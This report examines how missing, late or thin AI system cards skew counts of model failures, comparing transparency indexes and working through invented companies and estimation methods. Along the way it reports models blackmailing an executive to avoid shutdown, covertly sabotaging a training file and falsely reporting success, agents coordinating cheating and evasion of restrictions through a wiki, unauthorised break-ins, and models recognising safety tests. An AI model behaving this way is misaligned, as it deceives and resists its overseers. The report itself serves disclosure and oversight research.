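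Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for risk assessment both fell from B to C+, but that does not prove that their cards got worse. Two members of the December panel left and one new member joined, and the reviewers had broad complaints in July. One thought the companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and did not discuss how they chose which risks to test. Two of the six indicators could not have distinguished between the companies in July, because none of the nine had run an uplift trial on the model the institute assessed or commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations.

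The index improves greatly on a page count because specialists read and judge the evidence. They can see that a test was too easy or that a developer made little effort to draw out a model's abilities. However, the institute admits that it often cannot distinguish a company that tests badly from one that discloses badly, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all got an F for risk assessment in July. These grades are consistent with SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure for Chinese releases, but they don't show what testing the companies did privately.

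The grades are also a poor guide to ordinary failures because the panel looks mainly for evidence on weapons, hacking, automated research and loss of control. The panel would give little credit to a card with careful statistics on how often a model invents facts, though someone counting failures would need those statistics.

### Points for each disclosure

A points system replaces the panel's judgement with a fixed list of questions. The best-known is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. "Foundation model" is their term for a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use.

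Only ten of the 100 indicators directly cover the model's risks and the measures against them. They include whether a company publishes enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests, and whether it names the outsiders who tested the model. One indicator requires the company to test for risks before release and disclose the results at the time of release, so a card published six weeks late would not earn that point, however good it was.

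The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta lost 29 points in a year, about half of its score. OpenAI lost 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators since 2024, so the two years' scores are not strictly comparable. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training.

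Scores depend partly on who wrote the report. Seven companies submitted their own, according to Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that hosts the index: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers used public information to write the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all submitted their own reports, while the three lowest (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) did not.

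A company that fills in the form can explain where it disclosed something and can disclose more while doing so. Companies that care about openness are also more likely to fill it in, so the form may explain less of the gap than it appears to. Anthropic is an exception. The researchers wrote its report, yet the company satisfied nearly every indicator that OpenAI did and some that OpenAI didn't. OpenAI was ahead only on rewards for reporting AI flaws and on its policy for keeping and deleting users' data.

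The *AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov and colleagues, gives much more weight to safety. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of a model's score, and critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, count for 20%. Within safety evaluation, deception, invented facts, disallowed content and resistance to jailbreaks count for four points each, while red-teaming results count for one.

Mamirov and colleagues had three language models independently label what the automated search found on each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and used the majority label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it every month. However, they did not report comparing the labels with human ones, and their list has 23 items in the text but 36 in the table of weights.

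Each of the 50 models could earn up to four points for documentation of deception, and together they lost 148 of the 200 points available. They lost 124 of 200 on invented facts. The software searched well beyond formal cards and still found little detail on these two failures, which are among those users are most likely to notice.

A "detailed" label shows that a subject received attention, but not whether the developer tested it well. A developer that reported a weak test at length could score as highly as one that reported a demanding test. Mamirov and colleagues accept that companies might write their cards to score well, and they expect comparisons over time to expose this.

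### One developer, different results

The table compares the three systems. The brackets give the model that the researchers or the institute assessed. Wan and colleagues place seven companies in a middle group that averaged 36 points.

| Developer | Transparency Index, out of 100 | Transparency Atlas | Safety Index, risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle group (Claude 4) | About 80% | C+ (Claude Opus 4.7) |
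| OpenAI | Middle group (o3) | Not stated in the text | C+ (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | Middle group (Gemini 2.5) | Not stated in the text | C+ (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | Middle group, around 30 (Llama 4) | About 80% | D+ (Muse Spark) |
| xAI | 14 (Grok 3) | About 80% | D- (Grok 4.1) |
| DeepSeek | Middle group (R1) | Not stated in the text | F (V4) |

The widest disagreement is about xAI, which in December 2025 tied for last in the Transparency Index and was among the leaders in the Atlas. This is partly because the two studies assessed different models. The Transparency Index scored Grok 3, which has no card, while the Atlas reviewed the card for Grok 4.1.

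Much of the remaining difference between the ratings comes from the questions each one asks. Two-thirds of the Transparency Index covers training resources, distribution and use. xAI could disclose almost nothing on these subjects and still write a decent account of refusals and jailbreaks, which the Atlas rewards. The Safety Index panel also considered how good the tests were and found what one reviewer called "gaping holes", including no data on whether Grok could automate AI research. xAI can therefore say something about most safety subjects, but little about how it builds its models and not enough about any danger to satisfy an expert.

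DeepSeek is in the middle group of the Transparency Index, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, probably because it earns points for releasing its weights and describing its training. But the Safety Index panel gave it an F because the institute's staff had found no published tests of V4 for dangerous capabilities.

Meta's steep fall in the Transparency Index and its rise in the Safety Index are hard to read as a trend, or as a change of course within months. The first index assessed Llama 4, which had a short card, and the second assessed Muse Spark, which had a long report. Meta did publish more for Muse Spark, but the indexes also used different criteria.

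xAI has received transparency scores of both 80% and 14 out of 100 in published work, and neither score describes the Grok model that xAI sells today. Anyone who uses these scores should record the model, the date and who supplied the evidence.

### A checklist for counting failures

Someone counting failures needs answers to only five questions and can ignore most of what the indices score, including energy use, company structure and even results on weapons tests.

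1. **Does the card test the model's own conduct?** A high score on virology questions shows what a model could help someone do. It does not show the model doing anything wrong. Tests for lying, ignoring instructions or exceeding permissions do.
2. **Does it give rates and sample sizes?** If a behaviour never appears in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. For 20 trials that is about 14%, and for 2,000 trials it is 0.15%. "We observed no cases" could mean either.
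3. **Does it name the version tested?** Without this, a reader cannot tell whether the failure belongs to the model on sale.
4. **Does it describe failures in detail?** If a developer reports only "deception, 2%", nobody can tell whether a user who later posts a faked test result has found the same failure or a new one.
5. **Does it include outside testers' findings?** Outsiders may look for things the developer did not think of or did not want to find.

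The table applies the questions to four flagship models released between February and April 2026. Its answers come from the evidence sheets in the July *AI Safety Index*, which summarise the developers' cards and survey answers. The institute's staff compiled the sheets mainly to assess dangerous capabilities, so information marked "none listed" may still be in the card, and confirming that it is missing requires checking the card itself.

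| Question | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own conduct | Yes: audits of behaviour, a check for deception and a trial review of internal use | Yes: deception on typical ChatGPT prompts, and coding-agent sessions replayed to look for misbehaviour | Partly: how often it manipulates people, but otherwise mostly its ability to act unnoticed or recognise its situation | Yes: misaligned tendencies, sabotage and insecure code |
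| Rates and sample sizes | For ability tests, such as 1,507 cyber tasks; no sample sizes listed for conduct | For ability tests, such as 350 virology questions; no sample sizes listed for conduct | For ability tests, such as 50 cyber challenges; no sample sizes listed for conduct | For ability tests, with up to 30 attempts at a cyber challenge; no sample sizes listed for conduct |
| Version tested | The released version in the final round | The released version in the final round | An earlier version; Google described its later changes | The released version in the final round |
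| Failures in detail | Yes: case studies from manual reports and a scan of transcripts | Partly: misbehaviour sorted by type and severity | None listed | None listed |
| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute, on hacking and conduct | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the British and American government institutes | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others |

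Claude Opus 4.7's card is the most useful for counting failures, because Anthropic described individual failures as well as testing for them. GPT-5.5's comes next. The sheets name eight outside groups for Muse Spark, the most of the four models. Meta does better than Google here, the reverse of their Safety Index grades. Meta tested more of its model's behavior and ran its final tests on the version it released, but the Safety Index panel graded it well below Google, which had better evidence on the catastrophic risks the panel cared about.

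The sheets are most disappointing on sample sizes. They give exact numbers of questions and attempts for tests of what the models can do, but almost none for tests of how the models behave. Even published figures often lack the settings needed to repeat them. Reuel and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmark results they collected omitted at least one relevant detail of the set-up. Their collection covers benchmarks in general, so the share for safety tests could be higher or lower.

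The row on outside testers also needs care, because OpenAI and Google have the final say over what their cards include about outside tests, although OpenAI lets the testers check the facts in its summaries. Outside groups got at most two to three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro before release. Meta's outside tests finished before wide internal use began, while OpenAI's finished after its staff had been using GPT-5.5 widely. The public would learn of a failure that OpenAI's staff found during that time only if OpenAI chose to report it.

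The same questions can reveal something useful in a very short card. The sheets cite only two pages of xAI's Grok 4.1 card for tests of conduct, one for lying under pressure and one for flattering users. xAI reported that the model had become worse on both, so the card discloses two failures, more than many longer documents would. It does not mention outside testers. A compiler should record the five answers separately rather than add them up, because a total would give this card the same low mark as one that discloses no failures.

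## How missing, late and thin cards distort a count of failures

A count of known failures includes only those that somebody has published. A company that publishes nothing can look safer than one that tests widely and writes detailed cards, because the second adds many of its own failures to the count while the first appears only when outsiders find something. Gaps in the cards also distort the share of failures that developers disclosed first, and whether that share comes out too high or too low depends partly on how hard outsiders look.

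### The chain behind a developer-first disclosure

A developer is the first to disclose a failure in its model only if it tests or monitors the model in a way that could reveal the failure, notices the failure, publishes it, and does so before anyone else. Even a developer that succeeds 90% of the time at each of these four steps would be first to disclose only about 66% of its model's failures (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66).

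Developers do not test for every risk. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing its models before release for persuasion risks, including their use for election disinformation, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. OpenAI said it would deal with such misuse through stricter licence terms and research on detecting influence campaigns. That may be a reasonable way to prevent harm, but it makes OpenAI's cards unlikely to report persuasion failures, however many its models have.

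Developers also miss failures that they are looking for. In *Deviant Machines*, a study of incidents in 2026, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) of Georgetown University note that OpenAI's monitors read only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. If a monitor picks samples at random, it has a 20% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one sample, 49% if it occurs in three and 89% if it occurs in ten, so rare failures are the most likely to be missed. OpenAI took six weeks to catch GPT-5.6 Sol writing notes to itself during training about concealing its mistakes. Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts found three break-ins by its models at real organisations, and a later review found a fourth.

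A developer may know about a failure and not publish it. In late August 2026 two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. They traced the edits to OpenAI agents that had used the site as a message board for cheating on tasks and getting around restrictions. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* recounts the case, which Reuters first reported on 4 September. The activity began in May, and OpenAI officials had reportedly known about it for weeks. The researchers' own attribution is circumstantial because it rests on account names, the agents' behaviour and traffic from the cloud service that OpenAI uses.

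Outsiders were the first to disclose the wiki incident, although OpenAI had the information earlier. At about the same time, OpenAI wrote in its launch material for GPT-6 Astra that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight. TNW argues that OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific instances. The general statement about Astra should not count as disclosure of the wiki incident, because nobody could have learned about the incident from it.

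Developers write system cards for releases, so a count based on cards can miss failures by models that they use but never release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that reporting tied to releases can leave out a company's continuing use of such models for research and evaluation. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI calls IM1. Even a policy of publishing a card for every release would not have covered IM1, and the public learned of its role from an incident report.

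### Which way each gap moves the count

Let *d* be the number of failures that developers disclosed first and *o* the number that outsiders disclosed first. The number of known failures is *d* + *o*, and the developer-first share is *d* / (*d* + *o*).

If an outsider publishes a failure before the developer does, the failure moves from the developer's count, *d*, to the outsiders' count, *o*, so the total stays the same and the developer's share falls. If the developer leaves out a failure it would otherwise have published, and outsiders never find it, both the total and the share fall. If outsiders miss a failure that the developer was never going to publish, the total falls but the share rises, because *o* shrinks and *d* doesn't change.

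| What happens | Known failures at that developer | Share that developers disclosed first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes no card | Fall, unless outsiders find everything the card would have reported | Falls |
| The card is late | Unchanged in the end, but too low for anyone who counts before the card appears | Falls if outsiders publish any of the same failures in the meantime |
| The card omits failures | Fall by the number that outsiders also miss | Falls |
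| The card names a kind of failure without details | May rise, if a compiler counts the vague entry and an outsider's specific report as two failures | Could move either way |
| Outsiders search less | Fall | Rises |

Late cards distort the total least. They mostly affect who gets credit for finding the failures. For example, outsiders spent six weeks publishing Grok 4's failures before xAI published its card. Thin cards are harder to interpret because a reader can't tell why a failure is absent. The developer may not have tested for it, may have tested and missed it, or may have found it and left it out.

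### Three invented companies

Suppose companies A, B and C each release ten models, and every model has four failures. Each company then has 40 failures, so their models are equally bad.

A publishes ten cards at launch. They report 30 of its 40 failures, and outsiders find 5 more.

B reports 10 failures in five cards published at launch and is the first to report another 8 in five late cards. Outsiders are the first to report 13 more. Four of those 13 also appear in B's late cards, but outsiders published them while B's users were still waiting for the cards.

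C publishes nothing, and outsiders find 20 of its failures.

| | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Disclosed first by the developer | 30 | 18 | 0 | 48 |
| Disclosed first by outsiders | 5 | 13 | 20 | 38 |
| Known failures | 35 | 31 | 20 | 86 |
| Failures nobody has published | 5 | 9 | 20 | 34 |
| Developer-first share | 86% | 58% | 0% | 56% |

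C looks safest, with 20 known failures against 35 for A, only because none of its failures appeared in a card. Outsiders found half of the failures missing from cards at each company: 5 of 10 at A, 9 of 18 at B and 20 of 40 at C. They would have had to find 35 of C's 40 failures, or 88%, for C's count to match A's.

Publishing late does not change B's total of 31 known failures, but it lowers B's developer-first share. If B had published all ten cards at launch with the same contents, the four failures that outsiders reported first would have been developer-first, and the share would be 71% instead of 58%.

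Across the three companies, developers were the first to disclose 48 of 86 known failures, or 56%. That figure combines A's 86%, B's 58% and C's zero, so it doesn't show how often AI developers in general find and disclose their models' problems before anyone else. It would change if C released more or fewer models. If all three behaved like A, there would be 105 known failures, and developers would have disclosed 90 of them first, or 86%.

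Now suppose that outsiders find only 4 of C's failures instead of 20. Known failures drop to 70, and the developer-first share rises to 48 of 70, or 69%. The industry looks more candid and C looks even safer, although no developer has become more open. If outsiders found none of C's failures, the share would be 73%, the same as if C did not exist.

Developers were first to disclose 48 of all 120 failures, or 40%, and that share stays the same whatever outsiders find at C. Outside an invented example like this one, nobody knows the total number of failures.

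### Outsiders do not search evenly

Outsiders look harder at some companies than others, but the example assumes that they are equally good at finding every company's failures. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public reports of failures and security weaknesses in AI agents, which are programs that act through tools and permissions. They write that their counts "track who publishes". Companies with established disclosure programmes are more visible in the registry, and successful safeguards are seldom reported.

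A single source can have a large effect on the count. In the registry's section on agents built on generative AI, 75 of 336 records came first from one independent research site. Without them, the share of records involving real harm rises from 24% to 31%. If that site switched to another company's products, that company's count would probably rise even if its models stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the registry to rank companies. This warning goes somewhat against the interest of their employer, which sells security products for agents and so stands to gain from a long list of failures.

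Outsiders tend to test popular models more. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, examined GPT-4.1 partly because it expected many businesses to move to it from GPT-4o. TNW's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that researchers built most safety-testing infrastructure around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, so they may also have missed events reported only in Chinese. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for just 3.6% of leading Chinese companies' releases, so many of those releases are in C's position, with few outsiders testing them.

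If two companies publish equally little, the one that releases its model's weights will probably have more known failures, because anyone can test an open model, whereas testers of a closed model depend on access that the company can withdraw. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a proposal to protect good-faith researchers from the legal restrictions that many AI companies use to discourage outside testing. Such restrictions reduce the number of failures that outsiders disclose first, and so raise the share that developers disclose first.

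Some failures found by outside testers are public but cannot be added to any company's total. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025, and its tests have identified high risks in Chinese models. But ChinAI reports that the academy anonymised most of its results.

Tests can also miss a failure when the model recognises that it is being tested. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured how often models did this on a version of one of Anthropic's misalignment tests. According to TNW, the rate was nearly 80% for Claude Opus 4.5, 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a model that recognises more tests will have fewer known failures than an equally flawed model that recognises fewer. This would reduce the number of failures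 that both developers and outsiders find, so its effect on the developer-first share is uncertain.

### Cards guide the search

Outsiders often base their tests on what a developer has published. In the Claude 4 card of May 2025, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes contacted the authorities when it believed it was seeing serious wrongdoing. The software developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which measures how readily models do this when they have evidence of wrongdoing and tools such as email. Willison says the Claude 4 card inspired it.

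Browne also tested other developers' models. By Willison's reading of the results, in one scenario that encouraged the models to act boldly, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contacted the government every time, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B about 45% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini just over 25%. Browne posted results for Grok 4 on 11 July 2025, two days after its release and 40 days before the date on its card. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reports that it contacted the government 100% of the time and the media 80%.

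As a result of Anthropic's card, outsiders were the first to disclose failures in several other companies' models. A detailed card from one developer gives everyone a test to run on the others' models, which partly offsets the advantage of staying silent. But outsiders still have to think of any kind of failure that no developer has reported. A detailed card also makes it easier to find more failures in the model it describes, which may further raise its developer's count.

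### Developers choose what to report

Developers have reasons to leave out embarrassing results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* accepts that companies may disclose selectively to look good, and treats this as a general weakness of rules that rely on information from the companies themselves. Publishing such results can draw criticism, as happened with the Claude 4 card, which reported that in one test the model tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) reported a backlash on social media, with some people saying that the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. She thought the episode could lead other companies to disclose less.

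What developers choose to write about also affects which kinds of failure the public hears about. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues extracted about 3,000 distinct risks from nearly 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face and compared them with lists of risks from researchers and with real incidents. Developers concentrated on technical matters such as bias, while researchers paid more attention to wider effects on society. Most of those cards are for small models, so the finding may not hold for system cards from large companies. If it does, anyone who counts failures mainly from cards will undercount the ones developers tend not to write about.

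Developers also decide how to describe a failure. In July 2026 Anthropic described its models' break-ins as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was mostly to blame. It based this judgement partly on the models' written reasoning, in which they stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Someone counting model failures from the July description might have left out the break-ins, although Anthropic never disputed that its models had carried them out.

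Private reporting channels also distort the count, because a failure that a user reports to a company counts as developer-first if the company describes it in its next card. A company with a good channel can therefore have a higher developer-first share than one that is equally good at finding its own failures but ignores reports. Many companies' channels do not cover the failures that people notice most. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that only a minority of AI companies explicitly accept harmful output as a reportable flaw, since most focus on technical problems such as data leaks. A user whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may therefore post about it publicly or do nothing.

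### The blackmail test

The blackmail finding allows a rough check of the argument because Anthropic later ran a similar test on models from companies with very different system cards. In the original scenario, Claude controlled a fictional company's email account and learned from the emails that an executive who planned to shut it down that afternoon was having an affair. Anthropic then ran a text-only version 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. It wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way for the model to protect its goal.

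The table compares the results for seven of the models with the safety information that their developers published.

| Model | Developer's safety document | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 120-page card at launch, which disclosed the behaviour | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six-page card about three weeks after release | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | No card | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | No card | 80% |
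| DeepSeek-R1 | No safety evaluation until eight months after release | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | No safety results in the technical report | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Short card | About 0%, or 12% after a small change to the prompt |

Anyone counting blackmail failures just after the Claude 4 card came out would have found one model with the problem, disclosed by its own developer. Anthropic would have looked worst, and the share of failures first reported by the developer would have been 100%. The models did not change after that, but in the wider test five of the seven in the table blackmailed in at least 79% of runs. If nobody had reported the behaviour in the other four earlier, the developer was first to report it in one case out of five, or 20%.

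Anthropic counts as an outside tester for every model except Claude, which it develops. It had a commercial interest in showing that the problem was not unique to its models, but it published its code so that others could check the results. The rates do not show how often these models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately closed off the ethical options. It knew of no such case in a real deployment. This comparison relies only on the finding that the same test produced the same behaviour in models whose developers had not reported it.

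### GPT-4.1 and other missing or thin cards

A missing card can draw attention, as GPT-4.1's did. SplxAI wrote that the lack of a safety report should alarm any business, adding, "It did for us." SplxAI sells safety testing, so the warning also promoted its business.

SplxAI had set up GPT-4o as a financial adviser with 11 safety instructions. It gave GPT-4.1 the same instructions and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. CyberScoop reports that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than GPT-4o to wander off topic or allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI had warned that the new model needed more explicit instructions. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old prompt did not help, but SplxAI got better results by rewriting the prompt from scratch, which took four to five hours. Part of the failure came from using old instructions with a new model. Many businesses would have done the same,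 and could have learned of the problem from a system card.

Anthropic also tested GPT-4.1 in an exchange with OpenAI in June and July 2025. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often more willing than expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including requests for improvised bomb recipes and plans to attack sporting events. Anthropic tested the versions for software developers, with instructions that encouraged cooperation and some external filters relaxed, so ChatGPT users might not have encountered the same behaviour.

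In return, OpenAI tested Claude and found, for example, that Claude Opus 4 did worse on a set of tests for scheming when it reasoned before answering. The exchange added to the known failures of both companies, but not to those of Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers, because nobody in it tested their models. Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro, which did not work with Anthropic's testing tools. That model had no card of its own either, so any failures particular to it were less likely to come to light.

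Thin cards can leave large gaps even when they are on time. Google published the Gemini 3.1 Pro card on time, but the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets list no detailed failures from it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) put the model in charge of a fictional research project whose aim it had objected to. It interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. In one run it replaced a training file with zeros so that the planned change would have no effect, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Unless Google had already described this behaviour elsewhere, it counts as a failure that outsiders reported first. Two of the five researchers work for Anthropic.

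### What the 2026 incidents show

Lemieux and Abouzeid's list of agent incidents for 2026 has 16 entries, and 13 of them involve OpenAI, Anthropic or both. For nine of those 13, the developer is the only first-hand source. Most of them happened during training or internal use, where no outsider could have seen them. No entry is solely about Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer, although some of their models appear in an entry on simulations.

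OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents may misbehave unusually often, since both companies run very capable models on long tasks with wide access. But a company that had just as many internal incidents and published none would be missing from the list. Lemieux and Abouzeid probably widened the gap by leaving out incidents known only from press coverage. They acknowledge that their record depends on disclosure and cannot be used to estimate how common such incidents are.

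Outsiders have corrected parts of the record. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched public records of web scans and found agents probing public data providers as early as March 2026, two months before the earliest activity that OpenAI had reported. It could do this because the agents had left traces on the open internet. Outsiders cannot check incidents that stay inside a company's systems this way, so for those failures every developer that does not publish is in C's position.

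### When silence means little to report

A developer may publish little because its model has few failures worth reporting. C's 20 known failures could be half of 40, as in the example, or they could be the total. The published record and the developer-first share would be the same either way. If 20 is the total, C would have the safest models, and it would be unfair to assume that it was hiding another 20.

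The blackmail test gives some support for not assuming that every poorly documented model shares Claude's problem. Of the six models in the table with missing, late or thin safety documents, four blackmailed in at least 79% of runs, but Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick did so in fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4, which had by far the fullest card, had the highest rate in the table.

A separate card might also add little in some cases. OpenAI's Pro models, for example, may have few failures of their own if they only run an already tested model several times. And a long list of published failures can reflect how thoroughly a developer looks. Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models across the tests they ran. That Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures is therefore poor evidence that its models behave worse.

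A good result in a single outside test is weak evidence that there was little to report. Anthropic first developed the blackmail scenario with one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6, and a small change to the prompt made Llama 4 Maverick blackmail in 12% of runs. Lynch and colleagues warn that in their later tests they searched for scenarios that made particular models misbehave, so a low rate for another model may mean only that they had not found a scenario that would make that model misbehave.

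The excuse that there was nothing to report is most convincing when outsiders have searched hard, with tests suited to the model, and found little. GPT-4.1 is the clearest case against that excuse. OpenAI may well have had nothing new to report on the severe risks it told CyberScoop it prioritises, but two outside teams tested the model's everyday behaviour and found failures that businesses using it would have wanted to know about.

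## Correcting the count

A compiler can't recover the failures that a missing card would have disclosed, but can avoid presenting a missing card as a lack of failures. Five adjustments help, though each has a weakness. The table sorts the 86 known failures of the invented companies A, B and C by whether the model had a card. A published all its cards at launch, B published half of its cards late, and C published none. The split assumes that, of the 13 failures at B that outsiders disclosed first, 5 were in models with a card at launch.

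| Models | Number of models | Developer disclosed at launch | Developer disclosed first, but later | Outsiders disclosed first | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card at launch (all of A's, half of B's) | 15 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Late card (half of B's) | 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| No card (all of C's) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 30 | 40 | 8 | 38 | 86 |

### Mark missing cards as missing

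The compiler should publish the full list of releases with the count and write "no card" where there is none, instead of recording zero failures. C's entry then becomes "at least 20 known failures, no cards", which is hard to mistake for a better result than A's 35. Kumar and colleagues treat missing information this way in their registry of agent incidents. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources give no information on whether safeguards worked, so they code those entries as unknown and leave safeguards out of their statistics.

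A list of releases still omits models that a developer uses only internally, and labeling a release "no card" does not explain why the card is missing. The label also doesn't help when someone averages only the models that have cards, because doing so assumes that the models without cards are similar.

Very recent releases need a separate mark because their cards may still be on the way. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) handles a similar delay in incident reports by estimating how long reports usually take to arrive and adjusting the recent figures. This would work for cards if a developer's past delays predicted its next one. xAI's delays have ranged from 0 to 42 days, so the compiler can do little but wait for its cards.

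### Separate launch disclosures from later ones

In a count with only two classes, developers disclosed 56% of the 86 known failures. Splitting the developers' class by timing shows that they disclosed 40 at launch (47%) and 8 later (9%), all in B's late cards. The 47% better describes what a customer could have known on the first day.

The class of later disclosures includes both results that a developer may have held back at launch and failures that a developer found weeks afterwards and reported promptly. For example, whether Anthropic could have included its models' break-ins at real organisations in the Mythos 5 card depends on when it noticed them. A compiler could split the class further by date of discovery, but only where the developer has published that date.

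### Look separately at models with a launch card

Among the 15 models with a card at launch, developers were first to disclose 40 of 50 known failures, or 80%. This percentage measures how much of what the public eventually learns about a model was already in its card. It is useful for judging cards, but it leaves out C.

Companies choose when to publish, so they also choose which models enter this group. A company that released ten models and published one launch card, for its best-behaved model, could score 100%. The 80% also covers only known failures. The 15 models have 60 failures in total, and their launch cards disclosed 67% of them.

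### Compare cards of similar depth

Raw totals make a company look worse for releasing more models, and dividing by the number of cards removes that effect. A's cards report 3 failures each. B's launch cards report 2 each and its late cards average 2.4, including failures that outsiders had already published. Every model in the example has 4 failures, so the differences come entirely from the cards. The rate per card can be used to compare models only if the cards are about equally thorough, for example if the five questions in the checklist for counting failures have the same answers for each card. Where cards give sample sizes, the rate per trial is a better measure.

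Few real cards match closely enough. The checklist compared four flagship models, and no two had the same five answers. Developers also divide failures differently, so one card's "deception" may be four entries in another. In their study of agent incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid count one departure from a stated rule, by one agent or one coordinated group, as one incident, and they do not count repeats separately. A compiler needs a rule like this for both the cards and the outsiders' reports.

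### State the range that the missing cards allow

A compiler who does not know what C's ten cards would have contained can calculate the lowest and highest results they could have produced. The fullest cards in the example report three failures each, so the compiler can assume that each of C's could have reported between zero and three.

- If they had reported nothing, the developers' share would stay at 48 of 86, or 56%.
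- If they had reported 30 failures at launch, including all 20 that outsiders found, developers would have been first on 78 of 96, or 81%.

The developers' share is therefore between 56% and 81%. The total number of known failures is between 86 and 116, and it is 116 if none of C's 30 were among the outsiders' 20. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of calculation, known as Manski bounds, for incident databases, and notes that the range widens as the proportion of unreported incidents grows.

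The upper figure depends on the limit of three failures per card. Without some limit, a compiler cannot rule out a share close to 100%. Real ranges can also be too wide to use. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases. Even if those results showed which of the 31 models invent facts more often than some threshold, the other 96.4% of releases could all be above it or all below it. The range for the share above the threshold would then be 96.4 points wide, and the compiler should say that there is too little information for a count.

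The method works much better when less information is missing. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 33% of the records in which an agent had acted, but in some records it was debatable whether the agent had acted. Resolving all of these cases to make the figure as low as possible gave 27%, and resolving them to make it as high as possible gave 42%.

### Estimating unseen failures from two lists

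The range covers what missing cards might have disclosed, but not failures that nobody has found. Capture-recapture can sometimes estimate how many of those there are. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have tags. If 60% do, the first catch probably took about 60% of the population. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains how to apply the method to disease, using two lists of patients instead of two catches. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses a closer parallel, in which two inspectors check the same products.

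Suppose a developer's cards list 30 failures and outsiders list 20, with 12 on both lists. The developer's list contains 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all failures, the total is 50:

total ≈ developer's list × outsiders' list ÷ failures on both = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

The two lists name 38 different failures between them (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 remain unseen.

The estimate is correct only if the lists are independent, meaning that a failure's presence on one makes it no more or less likely to be on the other. Outsiders who read the card first and then test for what it describes will find many of the same failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If 5 of the 12 shared failures are on the outsiders' list only because outsiders had read about them in the card, removing those 5 leaves 15 failures on that list and an overlap of 7. The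 estimate then rises to 30 × 15 ÷ 7, or about 64, and the number unseen rises from 12 to 26.

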